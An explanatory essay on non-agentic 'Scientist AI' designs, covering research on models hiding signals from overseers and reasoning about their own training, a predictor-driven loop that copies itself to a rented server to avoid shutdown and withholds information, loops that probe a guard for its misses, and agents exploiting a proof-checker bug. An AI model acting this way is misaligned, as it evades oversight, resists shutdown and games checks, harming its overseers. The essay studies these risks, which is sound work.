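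In one variation of the loan experiment, the first step was no longer rewarded on the overseer's opinion. Instead, a frozen copy of the model finished the task, and the first step was rewarded if the final decision was right. The hidden signals came back. Training still reached only one step ahead, but the approval now depended on consequences. The Scientist AI's rule against training on the effects of deployed answers is also meant to keep actual results out of training. It is stricter than relying on an overseer's opinion, because the Predictor never earns approval for what an answer will lead to.

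The other result came from a sign error that, in one run, rewarded the model for mentioning nationality openly. The model went on hiding it anyway. The researchers think the model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this tendency affected which strategies it found during reinforcement learning. If they are right, reinforcement learning gave the model a reason to cheat, and earlier training influenced how it cheated. Goals may then not come from any single stage of training.

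### Models that reason about their own training

Some models now reason about training. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, October 2026) describes this behaviour in GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model. The two researchers, from the safety lab Apollo Research, were reading transcripts from standard tests when they noticed that the model occasionally considered how its actions might shape later models. For example, it reasoned that if it misbehaved, training might reinforce the misbehaviour and make it more likely in future. Nobody had prompted this, and the tests didn't mention training.

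The model seemed to protect goals that it believed its developers shared. Højmark and Newman point out that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to protect them by behaving well until training ended. Their best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, as the model learned to work out what would earn a reward. OpenAI had observed something related in one of its own models, which by the end of reinforcement learning aimed at capabilities sometimes reasoned so elaborately about how a test might be scored that researchers found it hard to tell whether it believed it was in training.

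OpenAI has since reported reasoning like GLM-5.3's in an internal model during reinforcement learning. In one example, the model reasoned about how training might favour one forecast over another. This is close to what the Scientist AI's designers most want to avoid, since an honest forecast should depend only on the evidence.

All of these models were trained to imitate people and then trained with reinforcement learning, so their behaviour doesn't directly test a system trained in neither way. Their behaviour may make a pure predictor look more dangerous than it is, because reinforcement learning probably caused much of their dangerous behaviour. It also can't rule out an inner optimiser that arises from prediction alone, because studying agents wouldn't show where the optimiser came from.

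The designers' proposal to train an existing model further on labelled records could help to separate these causes. Researchers could do this once with a pretrained model and once with the same model after reinforcement learning. They would then check, as in the test for disinterest described earlier, whether either resulting model changed its estimate of a fact when told that a particular answer would affect its own training. If only the second did, reinforcement learning would be the likely source. If both did, the designers would have to look for the cause in the text or in prediction itself.

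## What happens when a person or a loop of code supplies the goals

Suppose that a trained Predictor passes every test and really has no goals. Its owner can still make it part of an agent with five lines of pseudocode:

```
repeat:
    list the actions open to the program
    for each action a, ask the Predictor for P(goal | record, do(a))
    carry out the action with the highest probability
    add what happened to the record
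```

The goal is a sentence the owner types in, such as "the bakery has at least £100,000 in the bank on 31 December". The record holds everything the program has seen and done. In the expected utility formula, the Predictor supplies the probabilities, and the owner's sentence supplies a utility of 1 if it comes true and 0 if it doesn't. The whole program is therefore an agent, although its only intelligent part has no preference about the bakery.

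Bengio and colleagues foresaw that a user might do this, perhaps without meaning to, by repeatedly asking what an agent would do to achieve a goal and having code carry out the answers. The Predictor starts over with every question, but a program that feeds new observations into the next question gives the whole system a memory and some awareness of its situation. Fornasiere and colleagues would bar public users from asking what an agent would do, but that wouldn't stop the program above, which asks only factual questions about what would follow from each action.

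Supplying a goal also brings back instrumental subgoals. Say the bakery has a 30 per cent chance of reaching £100,000 if the program runs until December, and 12 per cent if somebody switches it off. There is a 50 per cent chance that the owner will switch it off in the summer, so the overall chance of success is 21 per cent. A new shop sign would raise this to 23 per cent. Copying the program to a rented server would raise it to about 28 per cent by cutting the risk of a shutdown to 10 per cent, so the program copies itself. This can happen even when every probability is honest and accurate and nobody has told the program to preserve itself. The program would also borrow money, collect passwords or withhold information from the owner whenever the Predictor correctly expected these actions to help.

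The wording of the question affects which subgoals return. Copying scores well only because the Predictor predicts that the program will keep choosing actions. The owner could instead ask for the probability of success if the program takes one action and then stops for good. A surviving copy would then add nothing to that probability, and the new sign would score highest. However, the program could no longer prepare for its own later steps, much like the agents that Farquhar and colleagues trained one step at a time. The change also would not rule out every dangerous action, since the program's single action might be to start a second program without the restriction.

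The goal is now a single line that anyone can read, change or delete. The designers of the Scientist AI consider this an advantage, and *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* proposes leaving any agency a system needs to auditable code or to people. But Omohundro's chess robot also had a goal that anyone could read, and it still had a reason to resist being unplugged.

Most of the difficulty is in the second line of the program. With 20 possible actions at each of ten steps, there are about ten trillion sequences to consider. If a person writes a short list of permitted actions, the program is a weak agent and fairly easy to predict. If a learned component proposes the actions, the program can be much more capable, but that component may have goals of its own.

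Hobbyists were running loops of this kind by 2023. Connor Leahy described one, AutoGPT, to Clearer Thinking. It came with the example goal of making as much money as possible, but Leahy asked it for an impressive piece of science. GPT-4 wrote a list of steps and requested a web search, and the surrounding code ran the search and pasted the results into the next prompt. GPT-4 then picked a link, stored a note that a certain class of compounds looked promising for treating cancer, and searched for papers. GPT-4 had been trained with reinforcement learning, so it wasn't a goal-free predictor, but the code made it keep going.

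Leahy expects his own design to fail in such a loop. If someone puts AutoGPT around a cognitive emulation (CoEm) and tells it to build nanotechnology, he said, "you die". The bounds on a CoEm assume that a person is asking for things they can understand and control to some degree. A loop writes its own requests, so nobody has to understand one result before the system starts on the next request. The system would still produce a causal trace, but the action could be over before anyone read it.

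### Answers as actions

In *From AGI to ASI*, a report by researchers mostly at Google DeepMind, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) argue that an AI may be an agent even if its owner never writes a loop. They accept that high intelligence could in theory exist without agency, but point out that an oracle is an agent whose actions are text if the world it answers questions in persists from one question to the next. The oracle has fewer ways to affect the world than a robot and less control over what happens, but its answers change what people do, and those changes affect what it is asked next.

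An oracle's answers can change what people do. Whether that makes it an agent depends on the definition. A tide table also changes what sailors do, but it doesn't choose its figures for that purpose. If an agent has to choose its outputs for the outcomes it expects, an oracle with no preference among outcomes isn't an agent.

Genewein and colleagues observe that an oracle that aims to minimise its future errors would have an incentive to make the world easier to predict, and another to manipulate its users into asking easier questions. For example, an oracle that predicted football results better than marriages might learn to give boring answers to people who asked about their marriages, so that they would ask fewer such questions. The Scientist AI's training rules are meant to exclude both incentives.

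An oracle with no stake in the outcome can still end up inside a loop if a person carries out the five lines of code by hand. A sales manager might ask it every Monday which of six offers would bring in the most money, make the top-ranked offer, and report the results to it the following week. This is safer than running the program to the extent that she leaves some actions off the list, notices when a suggestion is cruel or illegal, and stops working at night.

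The goal can be knowledge rather than money or power. Bengio and colleagues describe a loop in which the Scientist AI proposes the experiments that should most reduce its uncertainty, people run them, and the results are added to its data. Genewein and colleagues see several advantages in an agent that seeks only knowledge. It would have little reason to fool its own sensors, it would avoid irreversible changes, and it could share what it learned without losing any of it.

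A loop that scores experiments only by how much they reveal can also choose harmful ones. In the earlier example, there were two theories about a new drug: that it never harms the liver, and that it does so 40 per cent of the time. Giving the drug to ten people would almost settle the matter, because under the harmful theory there is only a 0.6 per cent chance that all ten would escape injury. A test on cell cultures would hurt nobody, but the loop would choose the human trial because it would reveal more. Bengio and colleagues would therefore have a Guardrail screen the proposed experiments, and they also warn against experiments that tamper with the source of the information.

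### Many services, or one agent

Eric Drexler doubts that combining capable parts has to produce a single agent in charge of them. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he complained that studies of superintelligence usually pictured it as a rational agent, an idea that began as an idealised model of human decision makers. He preferred to start from what AI developers actually do.

His slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), argue that AI systems come from research and development, which is a collection of tasks that AI can automate. As AI automates these tasks, technology helps to improve technology, producing a range of services that covers everything people do, including developing new services. A hospital that needed a new way to schedule operations would order one, and other services would gather the data, then build and test a scheduler.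 The services are general because together they can produce a system for any task, so no single system has to be able to do everything or have goals beyond its own job.

Drexler allows that people will build agents. In a passage quoted in the EA Forum's *Comprehensive AI Services*, he calls them "a class of service-providing products" and says progress doesn't depend on them. On this view, the bakery's program would be one product among many, with a limited task and an end date.

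Richard Ngo discussed the idea with Drexler for several months before writing *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), and remained sceptical of many of Drexler's conclusions. Ngo agreed that AI services would outdo people in many ways before any single system outdid them in every way. But he thought Drexler underestimated how far the services would converge on something like one goal-directed agent, so the model might describe the early stage of AI development well but the dangerous stage badly.

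Whether separate services act as one agent depends largely on how people join them together. A retailer might have separate services for forecasting demand, setting prices, buying stock and placing advertisements. If managers judge each one by its own standard, such as the forecaster by its errors and the buyer by its costs, no service is rewarded for serving the retailer's wider aims. The retailer could instead adjust all four together to raise quarterly profit. The forecaster might then learn to exaggerate demand, because higher forecasts lead to more advertising and more sales. Training would have made the four services parts of one agent, even if the retailer still described them as separate.

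Drexler's picture is therefore possible, but somebody has to keep the services' training separate. A Predictor that took part in this joint training would lose the protection its designers had given it, because training would reward its answers for their effects. A retailer has an obvious reason to train the services together, since it would probably make more money.

### A predictor as guard

Bengio and colleagues assume that some companies will build powerful agents whatever the risks, and want to use the Guardrail to veto those agents' dangerous actions. In the five-line program, the veto is one extra line that removes them from the list before the program picks the best action.

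Rules about harm are usually vague, so under the 2025 plan the guard estimates the chance that an action breaks at least one plausible reading of a rule. An owner might tell an agent not to harm customers, and the agent might propose selling their addresses. The chance of breaking the rule is perhaps 1 per cent if "harm" means physical injury, but it might be 70 per cent if "harm" means any damage to the customers' interests. The guard would block the sale because of the second reading.

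The guard would also reject requests that are almost impossible to satisfy. An agent told to double a company's profits in a week without any risk to anyone is unlikely to find an honest way to do it. It may well find a plan that technically meets both conditions but violates the intent behind them.

A guardrail can look only for harms that somebody has described. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* leaves this description to people, and concedes that a description able to withstand optimisation would arguably solve the whole alignment problem. It argues that the description doesn't have to be perfect in its design, because it affects only the Guardrail and the designers' analysis of the system.

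This reply works better for a system that answers questions than for one that guards a loop. The loop searches for actions that score well and get past the guard, so it is good at finding the guard's mistakes. If the guard misses one harmful action in a thousand, a person who tries one has a 0.1 per cent chance of getting it through, while a program that tries a thousand different ones has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, if the misses are independent. Halting the program after five vetoes would keep that chance to about 0.5 per cent, but it would also halt a harmless program after five false alarms.

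A clever agent wouldn't have to try ideas at random, since it could work out what the guard was likely to overlook. Bengio and colleagues therefore require the guard to be at least as capable as the agent. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) ask why anyone would use an untrusted system if a trustworthy one is just as capable and costs about as much to run.

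One answer is that the owner of the guard may have to deal with agents it didn't build. A bank, for example, can use a Predictor to screen requests from other companies' agents. Another is that the two systems may be equally capable overall but good at different things. An agent trained to write software might produce a working program at the first attempt, while a Predictor would have to compare a thousand candidates to find one as good. Checking the agent's program would then take one judgement instead of a thousand. But the agent would be doing the searching, and an agent with bad intentions could choose, from many programs that work, the one whose back door is hardest to see.

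Ball and colleagues also prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that for some possible language models no efficient outside filter can reliably tell harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones. So no guard can be guaranteed to work for every possible agent, though one could still work for agents of a known and restricted kind. Bengio and colleagues suspect that strong guarantees would require limits on how the agent is built, and suggest starting with a Scientist AI turned into an agent with its own guardrails. This would largely resolve the dilemma, because the guarded system would contain no untrusted AI, but it wouldn't help with the agents that companies already sell.

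### Nobody to say no

A system that gets its goals from a person has no reasons of its own to refuse a request. Connor Leahy told the Clearer Thinking podcast that if a user asks to be shot in the foot, a cognitive emulation (CoEm) "takes off the whole leg", whereas an aligned AI would refuse and bring flowers instead.

Most such accidents would be less dramatic. An engineer at a water company might ask which pressure settings would lose the least water through leaks overnight. The correct answer is to turn the pressure down almost to nothing, which would leave the fire hydrants dry. A human colleague would probably point this out. A Predictor would give the probability it was asked for, and the engineer would learn about the problem only if they asked about the hydrants or the people who set up the Guardrail had thought of fires.

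Other users will mean harm. Bengio and colleagues give the examples of designing biological weapons, writing propaganda to sway an election, and modelling how voters behave in order to suppress the opposition. The last is particularly awkward because a political scientist and a would-be dictator could ask exactly the same questions.

Power also depends on other people's willingness to help, so a government that needs fewer people has fewer who can stop it by refusing. Suppose a coup needs 200 officials, each with a 95 per cent chance of cooperating. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them cooperate is about one in 28,000. If software can do the work of 190 of them, the chance that the remaining ten all cooperate is 60 per cent. Real plotters choose loyal officials and frighten the rest, so the true difference would be smaller.

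Some present-day agents object when other agents cheat. Genewein and colleagues describe a 2026 case study in which a group of agents tried to prove mathematical conjectures for a simulated conference. One agent found a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and the trick spread. Several agents pointed out the cheating, tried to alert the organisers, and then staged a boycott. The researchers thought these agents could have contained the cheating if they had been able to impose penalties or call in the experimenters. Goal-free predictors would have had no reason to cheat, but none would have led a boycott if a person had told them to exploit the bug.

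However, a system that refuses to help with a coup because it objects to coups has a preference about what happens in the world, which non-agentic designs are supposed to remove. It might also object to something its owners are right to want, such as shutting it down. And an owner with full access to a model can often train its objections away, so those objections protect more against customers than against the company or government that controls the model.

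### Locks, audits and laws

The proponents don't claim that their designs solve these problems on their own. Leahy proposes restricting access. He expects any early system of this kind to come with something like a 200-page manual of things not to do, and to become deadly if someone posts the system on the internet. He would have its builders stop publishing, protect it as securely as state secrets, and use it mainly for research towards an AI that people couldn't misuse.

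Secrecy keeps the system away from terrorists, but it also leaves a very powerful tool with a small group that few outsiders can watch. As security gets tighter, more depends on how the people in that group use the tool.

The Scientist AI proposal relies more on audits. It requires explicit, audited criteria for every choice made outside the Predictor, including which answers to release. It also suggests that the harmful event the Guardrail checks for could be a concentration of money, computing power or political influence in the hands of a single actor, whether a person, a company or the AI. A Guardrail with this setting might block advice that would help a minister take over the courts, but only as long as the minister couldn't change the setting. The auditors would therefore need some authority over the owner.

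Bengio and colleagues say that technical measures alone can't deal with these risks, and call for laws, legal incentives and international treaties. They don't expect those to be enough either. Hostile actors might still turn a non-agentic AI into a dangerous agent, and Bengio and colleagues suggest that defending against one could require a safe superintelligent agent. They would use the non-agentic Scientist AI to find out whether such an agent is possible, which may end up helping to build one.

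### Directing reasoning that is too long to follow

Even a careful, well-meaning person can't direct a system without some grasp of what it is doing. By default, AutoGPT users had to approve each command. Leahy called this "at least the veneer of safety", and noted that the program also had a continuous mode that skipped the approval step. Genewein and colleagues expect growing pressure to drop such checks, because human feedback is slow and expensive.

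A person who needs 30 seconds to read and judge one step of reasoning can review 120 steps an hour. A thousand copies of a system, each taking one step a second, would produce 3.6 million steps an hour, so the person could review only about one in 30,000.

A person can sometimes judge a result without following every step that led to it. A passenger can direct a taxi without knowing how to drive, because she will recognise her own street. The same can be true in mathematics. Genewein and colleagues mention, among recent achievements of AI, a proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns the limits of quantum computers. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A mathematician can rely on such a proof without reading it all, as long as the theorem means what she thinks it means and the checker works, unlike the one that the agents at the simulated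 conference exploited.

Nothing comparable exists for a plan to reform pensions over thirty years. A minister might receive five options, each with a probability of success and a two-page summary of a million-step analysis. She can formally choose any of them, but if she always picks the one with the highest probability, her staff could replace her with the fourth line of the program and get the same decisions.

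Agreement alone wouldn't prove that she had lost control, since the system might be right. A better test would be to plant a serious flaw in the top-ranked option from time to time and count how often she and her advisers caught it. Their review would be a real safeguard if they caught nine out of ten flaws, but if they caught only one, her main role would be to take the blame for the system's mistakes.

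A Predictor could help them do better, because it can answer questions about its own users. The minister could ask how likely she would be to reject each plan after studying it for a month with advisers of her choice. If the answers were 4 per cent for one plan and 35 per cent for another, she would know to look more closely at the second, and could then ask which part she would object to. She could direct the reasoning on the few points that mattered to her without following the rest. This depends on the Predictor being honest and on her asking the question at all. It also depends on what the month of study involves, because reading only the system's own summaries might teach her to like the plan.

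## Whether systems without goals could compete with agents

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern argued that people who take time to review an AI's decisions will lose to people who let it act on its own. A minister who studies a pension plan for a month, for example, keeps control of the decision but finishes long after a rival who lets a machine choose. According to the essay, agents earn more because nobody has to approve each step, and they become more intelligent because they choose their own data, experiments and computation.

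### The price of approval

The argument about earnings uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering that once most of a job is fast, the time it takes depends on whatever is still slow. Suppose a task has 200 steps and the system needs one second for each. Working alone, it finishes in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. If a person spends 30 seconds checking each step, the task takes about an hour and 43 minutes, or 31 times as long. A system ten times faster would finish alone in 20 seconds but would still need an hour and 40 minutes with the checks, so the owner gains more by removing the person as the system improves.

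Gwern gives the example of a high-speed trading firm. If a human overseer accounts for half the delay in each decision, better software can at most double the firm's speed, so the firm is under pressure to drop the overseer. Gwern therefore wasn't surprised that a faulty trading program lost Knight Capital about $440 million in under an hour in 2012. With fewer people overseeing trades, a firm is less likely to catch a fault before losses mount.

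Human approval can also make the work worse. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves, but Gwern writes that by around 2007 teams were increasingly losing because of human mistakes, including misclicks. Suppose the person checking the 200 steps catches 80 per cent of the system's errors but wrongly overrules 1 per cent of its correct steps. If the system gets 95 per cent of steps right, checking cuts errors from 10 to about 4. If it gets 99.5 per cent right, checking raises them from 1 to about 2. But some errors matter more than others, so a reviewer who causes two small delays but stops one fraudulent payment may still be worth having.

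Owners can reduce the time a task takes by requiring human approval for fewer steps. If a guardrail referred only the riskiest 2 per cent of steps to a person, the task would need four checks and take 5 minutes and 20 seconds. Most of the protection would then depend on the guardrail.

By Amdahl's law, removing human approval saves little time when other steps take most of it. Gwern describes a system that predicts which chemicals would make useful drugs and leaves the clinical trials to doctors. If the trials take three years and a committee needs a week to approve each candidate, skipping the committee saves less than 1 per cent of the time. The pressure to remove people is therefore strongest in work that happens entirely on computers, such as trading, programming and defending networks.

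### Choosing what to learn from

The second argument, about intelligence, is that a system can learn from fewer examples if it chooses them. Suppose an engineer knows that a glue fails somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find the temperature to within a degree. Testing every degree takes about a thousand samples. If she tests 500 degrees first and then always tests the middle of the remaining range, she needs only ten. Gwern cites similar results from machine learning, where a program that can ask for the most informative example may need far fewer of them.

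Records that other people have collected also have gaps. Experts avoid the stupidest mistakes, so a model trained only on their work may never learn what those mistakes lead to. A collection of random robot-arm movements would probably contain no successful grips, because a grip takes a long series of precise movements. A robot that can try something, see the result and try again will learn to grip much sooner. AlphaGo similarly improved beyond the human games it had started from by playing against itself.

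Gwern also gives a "trivial proof" that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose to only answer questions. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. But the proof covers only performance. By the same reasoning, a driver who is free to ignore red lights need never arrive later than one who must stop, since the first driver can always choose to stop too, but that doesn't show that ignoring red lights is safe.

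A bigger difficulty is that Gwern uses "action" broadly enough to include choices a network makes inside its own calculations. Most of these choices don't require a preference about the world, and the Scientist AI's training rules would allow them.

| What the system chooses | An example from Gwern | Could the Scientist AI do this? |
|---|---|---|
| Which parts of the input to concentrate on | Attention, which language models already use | Yes |
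| Which stored records to study most | Extra practice on hard cases | Yes, if the choice depends only on the fixed records |
| The design of the network | Automatic search over possible designs | Yes, on the same condition |
| What new information to collect | Searching the internet for useful images | Yes, through the Scaffold, but only a later version could train on it |
| What to do in the world | Practising with a robot arm | Not if training rewards the Predictor for the results |

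*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* responds in an appendix to the objection that agents would outcompete the system it proposes. It argues that the Scaffold can search, query databases and gather information while the Predictor stays free of goals. New documents must go through the same labelling as the training records. They then enter the Predictor only as conditions attached to the current question, and don't change the network.

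This reply is convincing for the glue. After each test, the Scaffold adds the result to the conditions and queries the Predictor about the next temperature, so the Predictor also needs ten samples. The reply is less convincing for the robot arm, which may need thousands of attempts to learn a skill, because only a new version of the Predictor could learn from them.

The Scaffold's caution also requires more computation. An agent trained with reinforcement learning can produce its next action directly. A Scaffold might collect 20 suggestions and estimate three probabilities for each: that it will work, that harm will occur if the system goes ahead, and that harm will occur if it doesn't. That makes 60 estimates for one action, or 600 if the Predictor averages over ten sets of statements from the Explainer. The estimates can run in parallel, so the delay may be short, but the total computation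 could be very large.

A Scaffold that pursues a goal makes the whole system an agent. The designers' reply therefore shows how a goal-free component could remain useful in a competitive market, but it doesn't show that a goal-free system could win there.

### What agents can do in late 2026

When Gwern wrote, agents mostly played games. They have since taken on much longer jobs. The evaluator METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, estimates that public models have horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier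 AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions.

Suppose a task would take a person 27 hours, an agent succeeds at it half the time, and a person needs two hours to check each result. The agent needs two attempts on average, so the person spends four hours instead of 27. Someone who had to approve every action would lose much of the time saved. The advantage depends on a reliable check at the end, and METR's longest time horizons are for tasks that have one.

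The Remote Labor Index measures something closer to earnings. Agents attempt real freelance projects, and the score is the share of results that are at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3 per cent for its model Claude Fable 5.2. Most of the work would still disappoint a client, but clients want finished jobs, which a system that only estimates probabilities does not provide.

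Consumers can now buy agents as well. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month. They can browse the web, send email and buy things through whatever accounts the user connects, according to *Fortune*'s *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that month. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts for its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half. We don't know from this how much those people let Muse do. Still, the sign-ups fit Yudkowsky and Soares's explanation that companies make AI agentic because it makes business sense and users want it, which they give in *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

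These figures are strong evidence that agents are valuable, but weaker evidence about how much of that value depends on agency, because the underlying models also improved. A more knowledgeable model gives better advice as well as doing better freelance work, and none of the figures compares an agent with an equally knowledgeable system that leaves a person to act.

### Proofs, forecasts and advice

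AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts a protein's shape from its sequence, is the clearest example of a valuable system without goals. It learned from structures that scientists had already worked out, and it doesn't choose experiments or act on its answers. Biologists worldwide use its predictions, and two of its creators shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. But it answers only a narrow kind of question, and people had spent decades collecting the data it needed.

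Mathematics looks like another good case for systems without goals, since a proof is useful even if the machine that produced it never acts in the world. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 problems. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *New Math from OpenAI* (October 2026) that the company had given its model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. This resembles putting questions to an oracle, but a single prompt only shows that people did little, and the model may have done a great deal of planning and searching before it answered.

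Other recent proofs plainly involved agents. About 10,000 of them worked for 88 hours on OpenAI's solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, according to a September 2026 *Live Science* article, *Why would you ruin your career?* If each agent had taken one step a minute, a person spending 30 seconds checking each step would have needed about 50 years without sleep. The mathematician Carlo Pagano guided a team of agents that produced Google DeepMind's December proof of one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture in number theory. The research system that proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture found its proof on the third day of a run. People had more influence on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, guided the approach until, in Alpöge's words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

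So these results are poor evidence that hard research can be done without agents. They are better evidence that it can be done without many affordances, since proving a theorem doesn't require a bank account or email. Automatic proof checkers also avoid most of the disadvantage in Gwern's first argument, because nobody has to approve the steps. A loop of code could use a Predictor, an Explainer and a checker in the same way, but nobody has yet shown that it would find equally good proofs.

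In medicine, advice alone can be valuable. In *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026), Microsoft AI tested a system that asked questions, ordered tests and gave a diagnosis in simulated cases. On very hard cases it was right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 36 per cent for physicians who could use reference materials. In a hospital, a doctor could approve each test without adding much delay, since the laboratory may take hours. But the system chose what to find out next, so it had the freedom that Gwern thinks makes agents more intelligent. A Scaffold could give a Predictor the same freedom by prompting it for the test that would best distinguish the likely diagnoses.

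Another reply to Gwern is that agents and tools will specialise. It holds that training a very large model to predict fixed data is the most efficient way to turn computing power into intelligence, so a predictor will do most of the reasoning even when an agent uses the results. This has some support from evidence that pretrained models already contain much of the reasoning that reinforcement learning brings out. But the reply also implies that companies would build predictors and then sell them inside agents.

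### Buyers, insurers and governments

Proponents also hope that customers will pay for safety. Patriquin (2026), in *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, reports that major insurers have been reluctant to cover losses caused by AI, and that a KPMG researcher sees a widening gap in trust. One market research firm expects sales of products for AI trust, risk and security to grow nearly 500 per cent, to US$21 billion a year, by 2035. Most of that money might go to products that make agents safer, so the forecast is weak evidence of demand for systems that don't act.

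A company will choose the safer system only if it would bear enough of the loss itself. Suppose an agent earns a company $1 million a year more than a system that only gives advice, but has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing $5 billion of damage to other people. The expected damage is $5 million a year, so society would be better off with the advice-only system. But if the company is worth $200 million, it can't lose more than that. Its own expected loss is only $200,000 a year, so it will choose the agent even if the law makes it fully liable.

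Regulation could change this by making the company insure against the full $5 billion. The premium would then be at least $5 million, and the adviser would be the cheaper choice. If a country required every trading firm to keep a human overseer, no firm there could legally gain an advantage by removing its own. Gwern accepted that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow or stop the adoption of agents, but thought "the pressure will always be there". Governments would have to enforce such rules against companies that stood to gain from breaking them, and firms abroad might not face the same rules.

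Governments can also fund an alternative for reasons largely unrelated to price. The Government of Canada's *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance* (2026) presents the alliance as a way to reduce dependence on foreign technology, and the declaration names LawZero's work as a possible area of cooperation.

### LawZero's resources

That cooperation soon brought in most of LawZero's money. LawZero launched in June 2025 with US$30 million from donors and had raised more than US$35 million by the time the Gates Foundation gave it a grant, according to The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*. Its other backers include the Future of Life Institute, the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn and Schmidt Sciences. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article from a Canadian publisher, gives the launch funding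 as $40 million without naming the currency. That figure is probably the US$30 million in Canadian dollars.

In September 2026, Canada and Germany announced C$300 million (a little over US$200 million) for LawZero. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) describes the money as secured, but LawZero's announcement calls it a commitment of "up to" that amount. The plans include an office in Berlin and dedicated computing in Canada, in partnership with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

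LawZero had about 40 staff in July 2026. Sam Ramadori, its co-president, told Patriquin that it could have 100 within a year and well over 300 later. LawZero first aims to build a guardrail that other companies could attach to their existing models. Catherine Saine, who runs LawZero's operations, hopes to work with firms such as the Canadian AI company Cohere, and thinks LawZero might eventually offer "a totally new model". At its launch, LawZero planned to start with open-source models and scale up through partnerships.

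LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027. It has not yet published a test comparing a prototype with an ordinary language model, so nobody outside LawZero can say how much less capable the design is.

The leading companies have far more money. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to a November *Fortune* article, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. The whole Canadian and German commitment equals little more than a day of that revenue. The article also reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly for computing and infrastructure, which is some 4,000 times the government money.

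LawZero can test whether its method works without a frontier budget, by comparing its small models with other small models. Protecting people from the strongest agents would take far more money, because Bengio and colleagues want the guard to be at least as capable as the agent it checks. Unless the Predictor turns out to be much cheaper to train than its rivals, LawZero would have to persuade a large company or several governments to build it.

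### Measuring the cost in capability

A fair test would start with two models of the same size, trained on the same sources with the same computing power. One would be an ordinary language model and the other a Predictor trained on labelled records. Researchers would first ask both factual questions, including forecasts and measurements that neither had seen. They would then train the ordinary model as an agent, put a Scaffold around the Predictor, and give both the same jobs. For each job, they would record whether the system succeeded, how much computation it used, and how many minutes of human attention it needed.

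Using the Predictor and its Scaffold instead of the agent would be a small disadvantage if the Predictor answered at least as accurately as the agent and the Scaffold finished as many jobs with perhaps twice the computing. Many hospitals and banks would pay for the extra computing to get a system they could insure. The disadvantage would be large if the Scaffold needed hundreds of times as much computing, or kept failing at jobs in which the agent learned from its own attempts.

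METR's trend can be used to express the difference as a delay. If the Predictor and its Scaffold had a quarter of the agent's time horizon, they would be two doublings behind, or about seven months at the current rate. With a sixty-fourth, they would be almost two years behind. Lawmakers or cautious customers might well accept a delay of seven months, but two years would be much harder to accept because by then the agents would be handling tasks 64 times as long.

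Researchers should also look at where the Predictor fell behind. If it matched the ordinary model on the questions but did worse on the jobs, its main weakness would be in acting, and a better Scaffold or faster human approval might reduce it. If it did worse on the questions too, they would need to check the labelling first. If the labels were sound and the agent's answers kept improving with practice while the Predictor's didn't, Gwern's second argument would be the more serious one, because the system without goals would also give worse advice.
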